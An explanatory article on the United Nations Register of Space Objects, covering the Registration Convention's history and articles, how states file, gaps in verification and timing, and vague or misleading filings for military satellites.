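# The United Nations Register of Space Objects: Rules, Compliance and Lessons for AI Registries

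## What the UN Register is and how a satellite gets onto it

The United Nations Register of Objects Launched into Outer Space, or UN Register, is a public list of the spacecraft that governments have reported to the UN Secretary-General. The UN has kept it since 1962, and the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA) in Vienna runs it on the Secretary-General's behalf. According to UNOOSA's *United Nations Register of Objects Launched into Outer Space*, the list began as an aid to the Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS), where states discuss the politics and law of space. It later became a way to identify which government is responsible for each object. UNOOSA estimated in early 2026 that governments had registered about 85% of all satellites, probes, crewed craft and space station parts ever launched.

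States that have joined the Registration Convention, a treaty in force since 1976, must report their space objects to the UN. Any other UN member may report voluntarily under Resolution 1721 B, which the General Assembly adopted in 1961. The UN keeps a separate list for reports under each, but the difference has mattered little. Simonetta Di Pippo, then UNOOSA's director, wrote in *Registration of Space Objects with the United Nations Secretary-General* (2016) that no state had ever claimed a legal distinction between its objects on the two lists.

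### The rules underneath

Registration rests on the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the basic agreement of space law, which had 118 parties as of October 2025. UNOOSA's *United Nations Treaties and Principles on Outer Space* reprints the four articles that matter most for registration.

Under Article VI, a state bears international responsibility for its national activities in space, whether a government agency or a private company carries them out. The "appropriate" state must authorise private operators and continue to supervise them.

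Article VII makes a state liable for damage caused by a space object if it launches the object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. Any one of these makes it a launching state, and a single object can have several. Under the Liability Convention of 1972, which sets out the detailed rules, liability is absolute for damage on the ground or to an aircraft in flight, but a state whose object is damaged in space must prove fault. States that launch together are jointly and severally liable, so a victim can claim the whole sum from any of them and leave them to divide it among themselves. A claimant has one year to file, counted from the damage or from when it identifies the launching state. It must identify that state before it can send a claim, which is one practical reason to have a register.

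Under Article VIII, the state that carries an object on its registry keeps jurisdiction and control over it, and over any crew, while it is in space. The Registration Convention calls this state the "state of registry" and requires it to be one of the launching states. The space lawyer Stephan Hobe compares the arrangement to the registration of ships and aircraft, because in each case the law of the country of registration applies on board even when the vehicle is outside that country's territory.

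Article XI is the weakest of the four. States agree to inform the Secretary-General, the public and scientists about the nature, conduct, locations and results of their space activities, but only "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable", and each state judges for itself what is practicable. Some governments use this article to report satellites that they cannot register because their countries were not launching states.

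In commercial launches, these duties can fall on different governments. The state whose company runs the satellite must supervise it, every launching state is liable, and only the state of registry has jurisdiction. When one country builds, launches and operates its own satellite, as in most early launches, it holds all three roles.

### One satellite, three states

Suppose a company in state A owns a satellite and hires a rocket company from state B to launch it from a site in state C. C is a launching state because the rocket leaves from its territory, and B is one because its company launches the rocket.

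A's position is harder to establish, because the treaty refers to a *state* that procures a launch and here a private firm signed the contract. Some governments have widened the definition in their national law to cover what their companies do. Officials interviewed for UNOOSA's *Registration of Objects Launched into Outer Space* (2023), which had participants from 46 governments and the European Space Agency, agreed that every state involved in a launch automatically becomes a launching state. The wording still causes trouble in borderline cases. Spanish-speaking officials pointed out that their version of the Convention uses *promueva* ("promotes") where the English uses "procures".

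On the common reading, A, B and C are all launching states and any of them could register the satellite. The Convention requires them to agree on one, because under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty two registrations would put the satellite under two legal systems and entitle two governments to control it. The treaty has no rule for deciding which would prevail. UNOOSA's *Guidance on Space Object Registration and Frequency Management* (2015), a handout for builders of small satellites, states: "Only one State of registry should exist for a particular satellite." If two states file for the same object, UNOOSA notifies both of the problem.

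In practice, A usually registers the satellite. States that sell launches generally do not register their foreign clients' satellites, and the officials in the 2023 study gave control as the main reason. Many wanted the state of registry to be the one controlling the satellite, with its "hands on the joystick". One country had since changed its law to make the test legal authority over whoever controls the satellite. Officials also consider which state licensed the mission, whose company owns or paid for the satellite, and which state can supervise the operator. When no other state comes forward, a state with a launch site has occasionally registered a foreign satellite, unwillingly, to avoid leaving it an unregistered "orphan". Some launch companies now want to know the state of registry before they agree to launch a satellite.

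If A registers the satellite, B and C can still be held liable for damage it causes. If a piece of it falls on a house in state D, D may claim full compensation from C, even though C never controlled the satellite and is not registered as the state in charge. C can then try to recover a share from A and B.

Such launches are common. The US-based company Rocket Lab launched a radar satellite for Synspective, a Tokyo start-up, from the Mahia Peninsula in New Zealand, according to *Rocket Lab Launches Advanced Japanese Radar Imaging Satellite into Orbit*, a June 2026 report by the Qatari news agency QNA. Japan, the United States and New Zealand would be A, B and C. New Zealand's filing for April to June 2025, in UNOOSA's *Information furnished in conformity with the Convention on Registration* (2025), lists its registrations separately from foreign objects launched from its territory. Other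 missions involve far more countries. At an event covered by the trade outlet Payload, Ryan Guglietta of the US State Department said that one mission may have ten "multinational touches", and that getting the full picture takes a lot of coordination with the operator and the other country.

### The route of a filing

A company cannot register its own satellite. According to UNOOSA's *Resources and Reference Material for States & Organizations*, only governments can register objects, apart from a few intergovernmental bodies, such as the European Space Agency, that have accepted the Convention's duties. UNOOSA treats submissions sent directly by a company, a university or even a national space agency as invalid, and refers the sender to the responsible national official where it can. Di Pippo counted invalid submissions for 24 objects in 2016, up from 2 in 2006. The rule follows from the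 1967 treaty. By registering an object, a government acknowledges that the object falls under its jurisdiction, and a company has no power to do this on the government's behalf.

The satellite's operator knows what it is for and where it ended up, and passes this information to a national regulator. Depending on the country, the regulator may be a space agency, a ministry or an aviation authority. The deadlines that officials described to UNOOSA ranged from two days to three months after launch.

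The regulator, or another responsible office, then enters the satellite in the national registry, the state's own list of its space objects. A slide in UNOOSA's *Toolkit on Good Registration Practices for Objects Launched into Outer Space* (2025) gives the order as "National registration first!" Each state decides what its registry contains, and the results are uneven. Most participants in the 2023 study had set up their registries by law. One had attached its registry to the national aircraft register, and several countries with only a satellite or two kept an informal list, for example in an Excel spreadsheet. One official described a registration office that had no power to inspect or verify anything and was not responsible for the accuracy of operators' information. Another office routinely searched the media and other open sources to track its country's launches.

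The data usually go from the registry to the foreign ministry, and then to the state's permanent mission, its diplomatic office at the UN. The mission sends them to the Secretary-General in a *note verbale*, a formal diplomatic note. Some states do this case by case, others monthly, quarterly or once a year. The Convention's only deadline is "as soon as practicable", which has meant anything from days to years. One of the quicker countries enters each satellite in its registry when it authorises the space mission, so after launch it needs only the final orbital figures. It can file about two weeks after receiving them.

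UNOOSA staff first validate the submission by checking that it came through an official channel. They then verify that the state has used the right route, that the filing is compatible with the rule of one state of registry, and that the technical data are consistent. If something seems wrong, they ask the sender. The procedure does not include inspecting the satellite or testing whether its declared function is the real one.

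After editing and translation into the UN's official languages, the filing becomes a public UN document. Filings under the Convention appear in the series ST/SG/SER.E, and those under Resolution 1721 B in A/AC.105/INF. Early in 2026, UNOOSA's *Notifications from States & Organizations* (2026) listed 28 filings under the Convention and one under the resolution, from Croatia. All but three were still being processed.

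Publication can be slow even when a government files regularly. One note from New Zealand's mission is dated 20 October 2025. The resulting document, the United Nations' *Information furnished in conformity with the Convention on Registration* (2025), is dated 4 December and numbered ST/SG/SER.E/1305. On 23 February 2026, UNOOSA still listed it among the submissions being processed.

The Online Index is a searchable database that UNOOSA created in 2001 so that users need not search thousands of separate documents. It combines official filings with unofficial information from tracking data, space agencies' websites and media sources, which appears in green and in square brackets. It includes working spacecraft that no state has registered, so a government can check whether it has failed to register any of its own. People sometimes mistake the index for the register, but the index leaves out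 debris and spent rocket stages, for instance, while the register includes whatever a state chooses to report. In February 2026 the index was offline because of changes to UNOOSA's website.

### What registration does not do

Registration is separate from licensing. A national authority grants permission to launch or operate a satellite under Article VI, normally before launch, after considering matters such as insurance, the operator's finances and plans for avoiding debris. UNOOSA has no approval role. However, some regulators will not authorise a launch until the states involved have agreed which of them will register the satellite.

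An entry in the register shows which state has jurisdiction over a space object, not who owns it. Under Article VIII, launching an object into space does not change who owns it. UNOOSA's director, Aarti Holla-Maini, described the law loosely when she wrote in the foreword to the 2023 study that registration helps to answer the question of who owns what in space. Naming the owner or operator is optional, and about a third of the registering participants in the study had left the name out of their latest filings. One official said that the owner was irrelevant under national law and that only effective control counted.

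The register also doesn't give enough information to find a satellite. The orbital figures that states must supply are the time the object takes to complete an orbit, the orbit's tilt relative to the equator, and its highest and lowest points. These describe the orbit's size, rough shape and tilt, but not where the satellite is along it at any moment. Orbits change, so the figures can quickly go out of date. For example, the entry for the lunar lander SLIM in a Japanese filing that the United Nations issued as ST/SG/SER.E/1240 gives orbital parameters as of 7 September 2023, just after launch, but on the same page lists the craft as being on the Moon.

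Finally, a state's liability under Article VII comes from taking part in the launch, whether or not it registers the satellite. An unregistered satellite has no public record of which state is responsible for it, and it lacks the registry entry on which jurisdiction under Article VIII depends.

### Checking the list against the sky

Governments fill in the UN Register themselves, so finding objects missing from it requires a second list from another source, such as a tracking catalogue, which lists objects that someone has observed in orbit. The US military publishes a catalogue from its own tracking on a website called Space Track, which Di Pippo described as the most widely used source of orbital data.

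Matching the two lists is fairly simple because most governments quote the same identifiers. In practice, the US Space Force assigns each object an international designator made up of the launch year, the number of the launch in that year and a letter for the object. For example, 2023-137D is the fourth object from the 137th launch of 2023. An analyst can search the filings for the designator of each object in the catalogue. The registration share is the number of registered objects divided by the number launched.

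The count has to be limited to payloads, which are objects launched to do a job in space, such as satellites and probes. At the end of 2016, only 23% of tracked objects in orbit were, or had once been, functional. The rest were about 2,100 rocket stages and related objects and some 11,500 pieces of debris. The legal term "space object" covers a launch vehicle and its parts, so on a literal reading much of this should be on the register as well, but states have never agreed on that. Russia declines to register boosters and upper stages, and France and the United States stopped registering all of their tracked debris in 2005. Every state that registers anything registers payloads, so they are the fairest basis for comparison.

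A payload with no matching filing does not prove that a state broke a rule. Tracking can establish that an object exists and which launch it came from, but not who procured that launch or which government had promised to register the object. A state outside the Convention has no treaty duty to file, and a filing may also be late. The share of payloads registered from recent launches tends to rise as overdue filings come in, so that figure is hard to interpret without the last launch date it covers and the date of the count.

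## From a voluntary list to a treaty, 1957 to 1976

The Soviet Union put Sputnik 1 into orbit in October 1957, and the United States followed early in 1958. No rule required either to report its launches, so for the first four years of spaceflight governments chose which ones to announce. On 20 December 1961 the General Assembly adopted Resolution 1721 without a vote, asking governments to start reporting their launches. The resolution has five parts, which cover legal principles, the register, weather research, satellite communications and the membership of COPUOS.

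The UN General Assembly created the register in a few lines of *International co-operation in the peaceful uses of outer space* (1961), Part B. It called on states launching objects "into orbit or beyond" to send information "promptly" to COPUOS through the Secretary-General, and asked the Secretary-General to keep a public registry of that information. The Assembly did not specify what the information should contain, set a deadline in days, or address launches involving more than one country.

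The only reason the text gives is that the UN should be a "focal point" for cooperation in space, but later writers have suggested others. McDowell, an astronomer who has compiled an independent edition of the register, thinks the resolution was meant to calm fears that one of the superpowers would put weapons in orbit. The Czech astronomer Lubos Perek, in *The 1976 Registration Convention* (1998), traced the request to a simpler need to know what was in space. Jakhu, Jasani and McDowell (2018), in *Critical issues related to registration of space objects*, infer from the tension of the Cold War that openness was the main aim. These explanations are compatible, but the list could do little to calm fears of weapons, because states filed after the launch and the resolution did not require them to state what an object was for.

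### The first filings

The United States filed first. Its letter, recorded in UNOOSA's *Information Furnished in Conformity with Paragraph 1 of Resolution 1721 B (XVI)* (1962), was dated 5 March 1962 and gave information as of 15 February. According to Jakhu and colleagues, the filing covered 72 objects. The US government said it hoped others would send comparable information, because the registry's value would "depend largely on the co-operation of all concerned".

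The Soviet report arrived on 24 March and went back to October 1957. By September, COPUOS had circulated 16 documents containing registration data from the two governments.

Accounts differ on how the Soviet Union and the United States treated their older satellites. McDowell writes that the Soviet Union registered its pre-1962 payloads retrospectively and the United States did not. Di Pippo writes that both did, and gives Sputnik 1 and Explorer 1, the first American satellite, as examples. The United Nations' *Report of the Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space* (1962) partly settles this. It gives the period of the first American filing as February 1958 to February 1962, so the United States did report early launches. It left out satellites that had fallen back to Earth before the resolution, of which Jakhu and colleagues count 32, while the Soviet Union included its fallen satellites.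 Both methods complied with the resolution, which did not specify what a filing should contain.

The first public dispute over a missing entry came a year later. In June 1963 the United States wrote to the Secretary-General about six objects that the Soviet Union had launched into Earth orbit and not reported. In August it said its own filings were a complete registry of American vehicles in orbit or beyond as of 15 June. Both letters appear in a note to the law article *Outer Space Co-Operation in the United Nations* (1963). The UN had no means of finding such omissions itself and learned of these from a rival government with tracking stations. Jakhu and colleagues list six Soviet planetary probes, stranded in Earth orbit and never acknowledged, among the satellites still missing from the register. These may be the same six objects that the United States reported in 1963.

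Other countries joined slowly, mostly because few had anything to report. By 1974 Canada, France, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom had also filed reports. The United States sent far more than the resolution asked for. Between 1962 and 1976 it reported about 4,000 launched objects, about 1,200 that had come down, and about 50 that had never reached orbit.

### Six years of drafting

Governments found this voluntary system "quite satisfactory", in Perek's words. Pressure for a treaty arose because other space agreements had begun to depend on registration. The Outer Space Treaty relied on national registries but had no procedure for adding objects to them, and a claim under the Liability Convention required identifying the launching state.

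France submitted a draft convention in 1968. The main source for what happened to it is a speech by an official named Tuerk, who chaired the group that did most of the drafting. He presented the finished text to COPUOS in July 1974, and the United Nations' *Report of the Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space* (1974) includes his speech.

For three years the Legal Subcommittee of COPUOS hardly touched the French draft, because the Liability Convention had priority. Substantive work began in 1972, when Canada submitted its own draft and then merged it with the French one. A working group open to all members produced nine articles, most of them still in square brackets, which indicate wording not yet agreed. The group did agree that states would keep national registries and that the Secretary-General would keep a central register. The main difficulty was deciding what states would have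 to put in the central register and, above all, whether they would have to mark their spacecraft.

Supporters of marking wanted each object to carry a designator or registration number. They worried that if wreckage could not be traced to a launching state, the victim would have a right to compensation but no one to claim it from. Opponents replied that a mark would not survive re-entry or would cost too much. The technical subcommittee of COPUOS had already concluded in 1970 that a marking system able to survive re-entry was not practical at the time, for economic and safety reasons.

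In 1973 the United States submitted its own draft, and France and Canada replaced theirs with a revised version. The working group approved ten articles that year but left out marking. When COPUOS tried to settle the marking question that summer, some delegations called compulsory marking indispensable and others wanted no mention of it. Other delegations took positions in between. Some suggested applying a mark inside or outside the object during manufacture, and others would have made marking optional but required any mark to be reported.

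Tuerk's speech does not name the states on either side of the debate over compulsory marking. The burden would have fallen almost entirely on the Soviet Union and the United States, which launched nearly everything in orbit. That gave them an interest in the outcome, but it doesn't show how either of them argued. Tuerk said that the information required by the treaty largely followed what countries active in space had already been reporting for years. The treaty therefore made reporting a legal duty for launching states but required them to disclose hardly anything new.

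The group reached a compromise at Geneva in May 1974. The delegations that wanted compulsory marking accepted a voluntary version, under which a state that marks an object must tell the UN. In return, the review clause required any future review of the treaty to take account of new technology, including technology for identifying space objects, so these delegations could raise the subject again if marking became practical.

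A smaller bargain concerned the preamble, which in draft referred to an unfinished treaty on the Moon. COPUOS deleted the reference, but some delegations agreed only on the understanding that work on the Moon treaty would finish as early as possible. That work finished in 1979. The General Assembly adopted the Registration Convention on 12 November 1974 and opened it for signature in January 1975.

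### The treaty, article by article

The United Nations' *Convention on Registration of Objects Launched into Outer Space* has twelve articles. Article I defines "launching state", "space object" and "state of registry".

**Article II** covers national registration. A state that launches an object into Earth orbit or beyond must enter it in its own registry and inform the Secretary-General that it has set up the registry. Suborbital flights do not count. If an object has several launching states, they must jointly choose one to register it. They may also make separate agreements about jurisdiction and control, which that choice does not override.

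Many governments have neglected their duty to tell the UN that they have set up a national registry. Jakhu and colleagues found that by early 2017, 45 parties had sent the UN information about satellites, but only 33 states had notified it of a national registry. The United Kingdom began referring to its registry in filings in 1985 but did not formally notify the UN until 2015. China set up its registry in 2001 and told the UN in 2005.

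Article III requires the Secretary-General to maintain the central register and give "full and open access" to it. The drafters did not say how quickly entries must appear or who would pay for the work. For many years, anyone who wanted to read the register had to visit a library that held UN documents.

**Article IV** sets out what the state of registry must send to the Secretary-General about each object:

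- the name of the launching state or states
- a designator or registration number
- the date and place of launch
- basic orbital parameters, including the orbital period, inclination, and highest and lowest points
- the object's general function

The state must send these "as soon as practicable". It may then send additional information from time to time, so reporting a new orbit, a change of owner or the end of a mission is optional. It must also report when an object is no longer in Earth orbit, but only "to the greatest extent feasible".

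Article V contains the compromise on marking. If an object carries its designator or registration number, the state of registry must notify the Secretary-General, who records the fact. Jakhu and colleagues write that states are expected to mark their objects, but this overstates the text, which only requires states to report markings. Some delegations had wanted mandatory marking, but it might not have helped much in orbit, where Perek considers markings of little use because the objects are far away and moving. On the ground, investigators can sometimes identify debris from a marking, but also from its shape or material.

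Article VI lets a state ask other parties for help when it has suffered damage from a space object, or faces a dangerous one, and cannot identify the object from the register. The other parties, in particular those with tracking equipment, must help to the greatest extent feasible. The requesting state must describe when and how the event happened, as far as it can, and the governments must then agree on the arrangements. Tuerk described this article as a complement to the one on marking, since both are meant to trace an unidentified object to its source.

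In *The Registration Convention*, the Leiden space lawyer von der Dunk (2003) writes that Article VI is the only article that gives a distinct right to countries without their own launchers, and he doubts that the right is worth much. A state with radars must try to help identify an object that has caused damage, but it doesn't have to succeed, and two governments could agree on the same help without the Convention.

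**Article VII** allows international organisations that conduct space activities to take part in the system. An organisation must declare that it accepts the Convention's rights and obligations, and most of its member states must be parties to both the Convention and the Outer Space Treaty. Members that are parties must take "all appropriate steps" to ensure that the organisation makes the declaration. Four organisations have done so: the European Space Agency in 1979, the weather-satellite organisation EUMETSAT in 1997, the European Telecommunications Satellite Organization in 2014 and Intersputnik in 2018. Others, such as the satellite operator INTELSAT before its privatisation, never did.

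Article VIII covers signature and ratification, Article XI lets a party leave on a year's notice, and Article XII lists the languages of the treaty.

**Article IX** allows any party to propose an amendment. An amendment takes effect once a majority of parties have accepted it, but only for the parties that accept it, so two versions of the treaty could be in operation at once.

Article X put a review of the Convention on the General Assembly's agenda ten years after it entered into force. Once the Convention had been in force for five years, a third of the parties could also request a review conference, which would be held if a majority of all parties agreed. With 78 parties, 26 must request the conference and 40 must agree to it.

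The ten-year review took place in 1986. Perek reports that some governments proposed improvements, but the prevailing view was to leave the treaty as it was. The Assembly urged more states to join and asked the Secretary-General for a report on how the Convention had worked. That report found that governments had registered nearly 98% of the functional objects launched between September 1976 and October 1986, which gave them little reason to reopen the text. Perek himself was wary of renegotiating the Convention, and thought launching agencies could agree on a standard format and a maximum delay without amending it.

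The treaty is far more detailed than the resolution, though not stricter on every point.

| | Resolution 1721 B (1961) | Registration Convention (1974) |
|---|---|---|
| Addressed to | All states that launch objects | States that have joined, and organisations that accept its duties |
| Legal force | A request | A binding treaty |
| National registry | Not mentioned | Required, with notice to the UN |
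| Launches by several states | Not mentioned | Launching states jointly choose one to register |
| Contents of a report | Not specified | Five required items |
| Timing | "Promptly" | "As soon as practicable" |
| Later changes | Not mentioned | Optional |
| Re-entry | Not mentioned | Required "to the greatest extent feasible" |
| Marking | Not mentioned | Voluntary, but states must report any marks |
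| Help in identifying an object | Not mentioned | Other parties must respond as far as feasible |
| Public access | "Public registry" | "Full and open access" |
| Verification, sanctions, disputes | None | None |
| Review | None set | After ten years, or at the parties' request |

### What the text leaves open

On timing, the treaty is if anything weaker than the resolution it was supposed to improve on. The resolution's "promptly" at least suggests speed, whereas the treaty says "as soon as practicable". Tuerk told COPUOS that this phrase set no specific time and left the matter to the state of registry. Jakhu and colleagues argue that in the internet age it should mean hours or days. That would be a sensible rule, but the drafters chose not to write it, and a government accused of lateness could quote Tuerk's explanation in its defence.

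Governments could file quickly when they wanted to, even with the technology of the time. When the Soviet satellite Cosmos 1402 fell to Earth on 7 February 1983, the Soviet mission wrote to the UN the same day, and the UN published the note two days later. Reports of ordinary launches usually took months. Perek concluded that states were filing as soon as convenient, which he found understandable because it is easier to report several months of launches in one batch.

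The treaty also requires states to report orbital figures for each satellite, but it does not specify what date the figures must describe. A satellite may pass through one or more temporary orbits before reaching its working orbit. A state can therefore file figures that were correct for a few hours and omit where the satellite went next, as the United States has done with classified satellites.

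The Convention does not define "general function" either. A state can choose a phrase broad enough to cover both a weather satellite and a spy satellite, and some have. Jakhu and colleagues argue that objective international standards, not the filing state's judgement, should determine the description. The Convention contains no such standards and does not assign anyone to write them.

The Registration Convention does not provide for verification. The Secretary-General must record what states send and make it available, but has no express power to question it. In January 2013, for example, North Korea told the UN that it had launched a satellite the month before to survey crops, forests and natural disasters. Jakhu and colleagues say that the Secretary-General seems to have registered this without inquiry, and they doubt that another state could have challenged the entry on the ground that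 the launch violated Security Council resolutions. They think this is reasonable, because North Korea had put a satellite into orbit, so openness required an entry, and an entry does not make a launch lawful.

A state that files late, vaguely or not at all faces no penalty under the Convention. Another party can protest or bring a legal claim under general international law, but the treaty provides no procedure for doing so. The Liability Convention, adopted three years earlier, provides for a claims commission when governments can't settle a case. The Registration Convention has nothing comparable, even for the predictable dispute in which two launching states each expect the other to register a satellite. Jakhu and colleagues propose making the state that provided the rocket responsible for registration in that case. The Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague adopted optional rules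 for space disputes in 2011, but nobody had used them by the time Jakhu and colleagues wrote.

How serious these gaps are depends on what the register is for. The preamble gives identification as a main purpose, which undated orbits and slow filings severely hinder. Perek thought the Convention could help identify objects only in exceptional cases, and that its greatest value lay in the state's acknowledgement of responsibility. A missing entry loses that acknowledgement, but an entry with a useless orbit and an empty description still provides it.

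### Who has joined

The Convention needed five ratifications to enter into force. France, Bulgaria, Sweden and Canada had deposited theirs by August 1976, and the United States deposited the fifth on 15 September. The Soviet Union joined in January 1978 and the United Kingdom that March.

Membership of the Registration Convention has grown slowly, from 39 states in 1997 to 44 at the start of 2003, 63 in early 2017 and 78 in January 2026. Malaysia was among the latest to join, in September 2025. Burundi, Iran and Singapore signed in the 1970s but have never ratified. The Outer Space Treaty has far more parties.

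Von der Dunk explains the shortfall by how little a country without launchers would gain from joining. It can consult the register anyway, because access is open to everyone. Joining gives it standing to complain when another party breaks the rules, but that is a weak incentive when the rules have so many loopholes and no sanctions. His explanation works less well for countries that had satellites and stayed out for years. Italy joined in 2005, Brazil in 2006, Saudi Arabia in 2012, Portugal in 2018 and Luxembourg in 2021.

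### Whether the resolution binds the rest

Only Resolution 1721 B covers states outside the Convention. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding in themselves, but Jakhu and colleagues argue that this one has become part of customary international law and so obliges every spacefaring state to report its launches.

Custom becomes law when states follow a practice generally and consistently because they believe the law requires it, a belief lawyers call *opinio juris*. As evidence of the practice, the three cite the 23 states that had filed under the resolution by the start of 2017, nine of which were still outside the Convention, and the nearly 6,000 objects on the resolution's list. They single out Luxembourg, which had registered 116 objects without being a party. They then say that states have been filing because they believe they are legally obliged to.

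The practice is real, but weaker than the totals make it look. About 4,000 of the objects come from American filings before 1976. Once a state joins the Convention, the treaty requires it to file, so its filings are poor evidence of a separate custom. The remaining evidence comes mainly from states outside the Convention, whose record is patchy. Even Luxembourg, the model case, made its first filing up to nine years late. It announced six satellites in May 1997, and the earliest had been in orbit since 1988. In the same paper, Jakhu and colleagues list a dozen governments, both parties and non-parties to the Convention, that had not registered any of their satellites.

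There is even less evidence that states believed the law required them to file. The three cite no government that said it was obliged to file under the resolution. In 1962 the United States spoke of hope and cooperation, terms governments do not usually use for a legal duty. Di Pippo, whose office received the filings, called them voluntary and wrote that registration first became mandatory with the Convention. The Convention's preamble expresses the desire for a register kept "on a mandatory basis", which suggests that states in 1974 did not think they already had one. A custom could have formed since then, but anyone who claims this would have to show when.

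Some evidence does support the claim that the resolution is binding. The resolution uses the words "on a voluntary basis" only for a separate exchange of information about space activities, not for launch reports, so the Assembly may have had a stronger expectation that states would report launches. In 1963 the United States considered a missing report serious enough to complain about in a formal letter. And no state has claimed a legal distinction between the two lists. This evidence is consistent with a strong expectation that states will report, but it does not establish that they believe they must, and the claim fails without that belief.

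If the three are right, the obligation would still be modest. They accept that the resolution lets each state decide what kind of information to file and how much. A government outside the Convention would have to report each launch promptly, but would not have to give an orbit or a function.

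## Secret satellites and uninformative filings

Parties to the Registration Convention must give an orbit and a general function for every object, including military ones. Governments have registered most of their secret satellites, but without revealing what they do or, in some cases, where they are. Jakhu and colleagues write that military satellites go unreported "more often than not", but their list of missing entries does not support this. They judge that only 17 of the missing objects were probably left out on purpose, and six of those are planetary probes.

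### Stock phrases

In March 1962 the Soviet Union began launching satellites under the name Kosmos (Cosmos in UN documents). Its stated aim was to continue "the study of outer space". Kosmos 4 returned to Earth after only four days. Perry writes in *Recoverable Kosmos Satellites for Military Reconnaissance* that this made it clear the name covered a variety of missions. From 1962, observers at Kettering Grammar School in England sorted the satellites into groups by their orbits, launch times, launch sites, flight lengths and short-wave radio signals.

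In its UN filings, the Soviet Union described its military satellites as engaged in "investigation of the upper atmosphere and outer space". Other public lists described them more plainly. For example, the ITU, the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies, listed Kosmos 889, which flew for twelve days in early 1977, as a "reconnaissance satellite".

The United States sorts its space objects into lettered categories. Category C, whose wording dates from 1976, covers spacecraft engaged in practical applications of space technology "such as weather or communications". The US government used this category for a photographic reconnaissance satellite launched in August 2013. Jakhu and colleagues call the wording a "bare-faced prevarication". It is not literally false, since photographing other countries is a practical application, but the two examples mislead the reader.

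| State | Satellite | Function given to the UN |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Military satellites in general | "Investigation of the upper atmosphere and outer space" |
| United States | Photographic reconnaissance satellite, launched August 2013 | Practical applications "such as weather or communications" |
| China | Yaogan 19, military reconnaissance, launched November 2013 | "Remote sensing" |
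| Russia | Meridian, launched November 2010 | Assignments for the Ministry of Defence |
| France | Elisa, electronic intelligence | "Microsatellite d'écoute" (listening microsatellite) |

Russia's wording gives the satellite's user but not its purpose, so it could describe a navigation satellite as well as a spy satellite. China names the technique and leaves out the user. France came closest to a plain description, but it did not use the word "military" either.

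The American and Russian phrases were still in use in 2025. The United Nations' *Information furnished in conformity with the Convention on Registration of Objects* (2025) reproduces the US filing for March and April of that year, which lists twelve satellites, USA 487 to USA 498, in category C. The United States gives these numbered names to its military and intelligence satellites. An earlier filing, which the United Nations published under the same title, lists 24 satellites launched that January, USA 463 to USA 486, in the same category.

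Starlink's internet satellites and NASA's SPHEREx space telescope are also in category C. The United States has a separate category B for research and exploration of outer space, which would describe a telescope much better. Category C has become a default, and filings are vague even for satellites that nobody needs to hide.

Russia described three satellites launched in February 2025, Kosmos 2581 to 2583, as intended for missions on behalf of its defence ministry. The filing appears in French in the United Nations' *Renseignements fournis conformément à la Convention sur l'immatriculation des objets* (2025). Russia used nearly the same words for four more satellites the next month.

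### Missing and misleading orbits

Jakhu and colleagues found that states had supplied orbital figures for 6,041 of 6,586 registered satellites, or 92%. The other 545 were:

- 237 US satellites
- 156 satellites and probes in deep space or on paths leaving the Earth
- 81 geostationary satellites from countries other than the United States and Russia
- 45 Russian or Soviet satellites
- 26 satellites from other countries, with no known reason for the gap

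The deep-space group is easy to excuse, because the required figures describe an orbit around the Earth. A geostationary satellite stays above one point on the equator at a known height, and many states give only its longitude, which is more useful for finding it. The 237 American cases are harder to excuse, but secrecy does not explain all of them. The United States also left out the orbits of some civilian and military payloads that had re-entered before the reporting period ended. Jakhu and colleagues think this breaches the Convention.

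USA 197, launched in 2007, shows how a complete filing can still mislead. The US filing put both the satellite and its Delta 4 rocket stage in an orbit lasting about 11 hours, with a low point of 918 km and a high point of 36,319 km. The rocket stage flew that orbit for a few hours with the satellite still attached, then moved to a quite different orbit before releasing the satellite. USA 197 was therefore never on its registered orbit as a separate object. Someone relying on the register would look for it in the wrong place, and an observer who spotted it could not match it to its entry. According to Jakhu and colleagues, this was standard US practice for classified payloads.

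The United States registered USA 72, a secret military satellite, 24 years late and gave no orbit, so the entry confirms little more than that the satellite existed.

In 2018 Jakhu and colleagues thought that no other state had used such tricks when reporting orbits. A Russian filing for March 2025, which the United Nations issued under the same French title, contains similar-looking figures. Russia gave a high point of 1,403.5 km and a low point of 82.15 km for Kosmos 2585, 2586 and 2587, and a low point of 33.7 km for Kosmos 2584. The air at those low points would bring a satellite down almost at once. The figures may describe the ascent, before an engine burn raised the low point, which would make them a Russian counterpart to USA 197. They may also be a mistake, because the heights for the first three satellites imply an orbital period of nearly 100 minutes and Russia filed 97.8. Its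 figures for the three February satellites are plausible and agree with one another.

Carelessness accounts for some bad data. In filings for US military satellites launched in 1978, one set of heights seems to be in nautical miles instead of kilometres. In another set, someone forgot to subtract the Earth's radius, so the heights are about 6,400 km too large. Jakhu and colleagues suspect that officials made these mistakes when merging data from a classified source with the figures for ordinary satellites.

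The American figures for 2025 look better than those for USA 197. Eleven of the USA satellites went up together on 21 March, and the filing lists a slightly different orbit for each, so the figures must date from after the satellites separated. The United States disclosed the orbits of these satellites but withheld their function.

### Satellites listed as debris

Jakhu and colleagues also describe five secret American satellites that appear in the tracking catalogue as debris, although observers have seen them manoeuvre. The United States registered four of the five with the UN, but only as debris, and gave no orbit for one of those four. It did not register the fifth, launched in 2012.

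These entries are worse than the vague ones because a reader who sees "debris" has no reason to look further, whereas one who sees category C knows that a working satellite exists and can wonder what it does. McDowell (1994), in *Unregistered Satellites Hall of Shame*, wrote that the Convention was meant to stop states from hiding payloads, and that a state could hide one by passing it off as a dead object. He would therefore have liked every state to register its rocket stages and debris as well as its satellites.

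A possible early case is an American object from 1961. *UN Registry*, McDowell's edition of the register, notes that the United States registered it as non-functional, although other evidence suggests that it was a technology satellite. That could have been a clerical error. The United States made the opposite mistake in 2004, when it registered a spent rocket stage as Celestis 4, the name of a payload that had been removed from the rocket before launch.

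### Why the UN does not correct the record

UNOOSA can query a filing that looks wrong, but it cannot correct a government's figures. As a result, the United Nations published Russia's filing for July 2025 with a high point of 91.37 km, a low point of 51.67 km, an inclination of 348 degrees and a period of 335 minutes for the cargo ship Progress MS-31. No orbit can have an inclination above 180 degrees.

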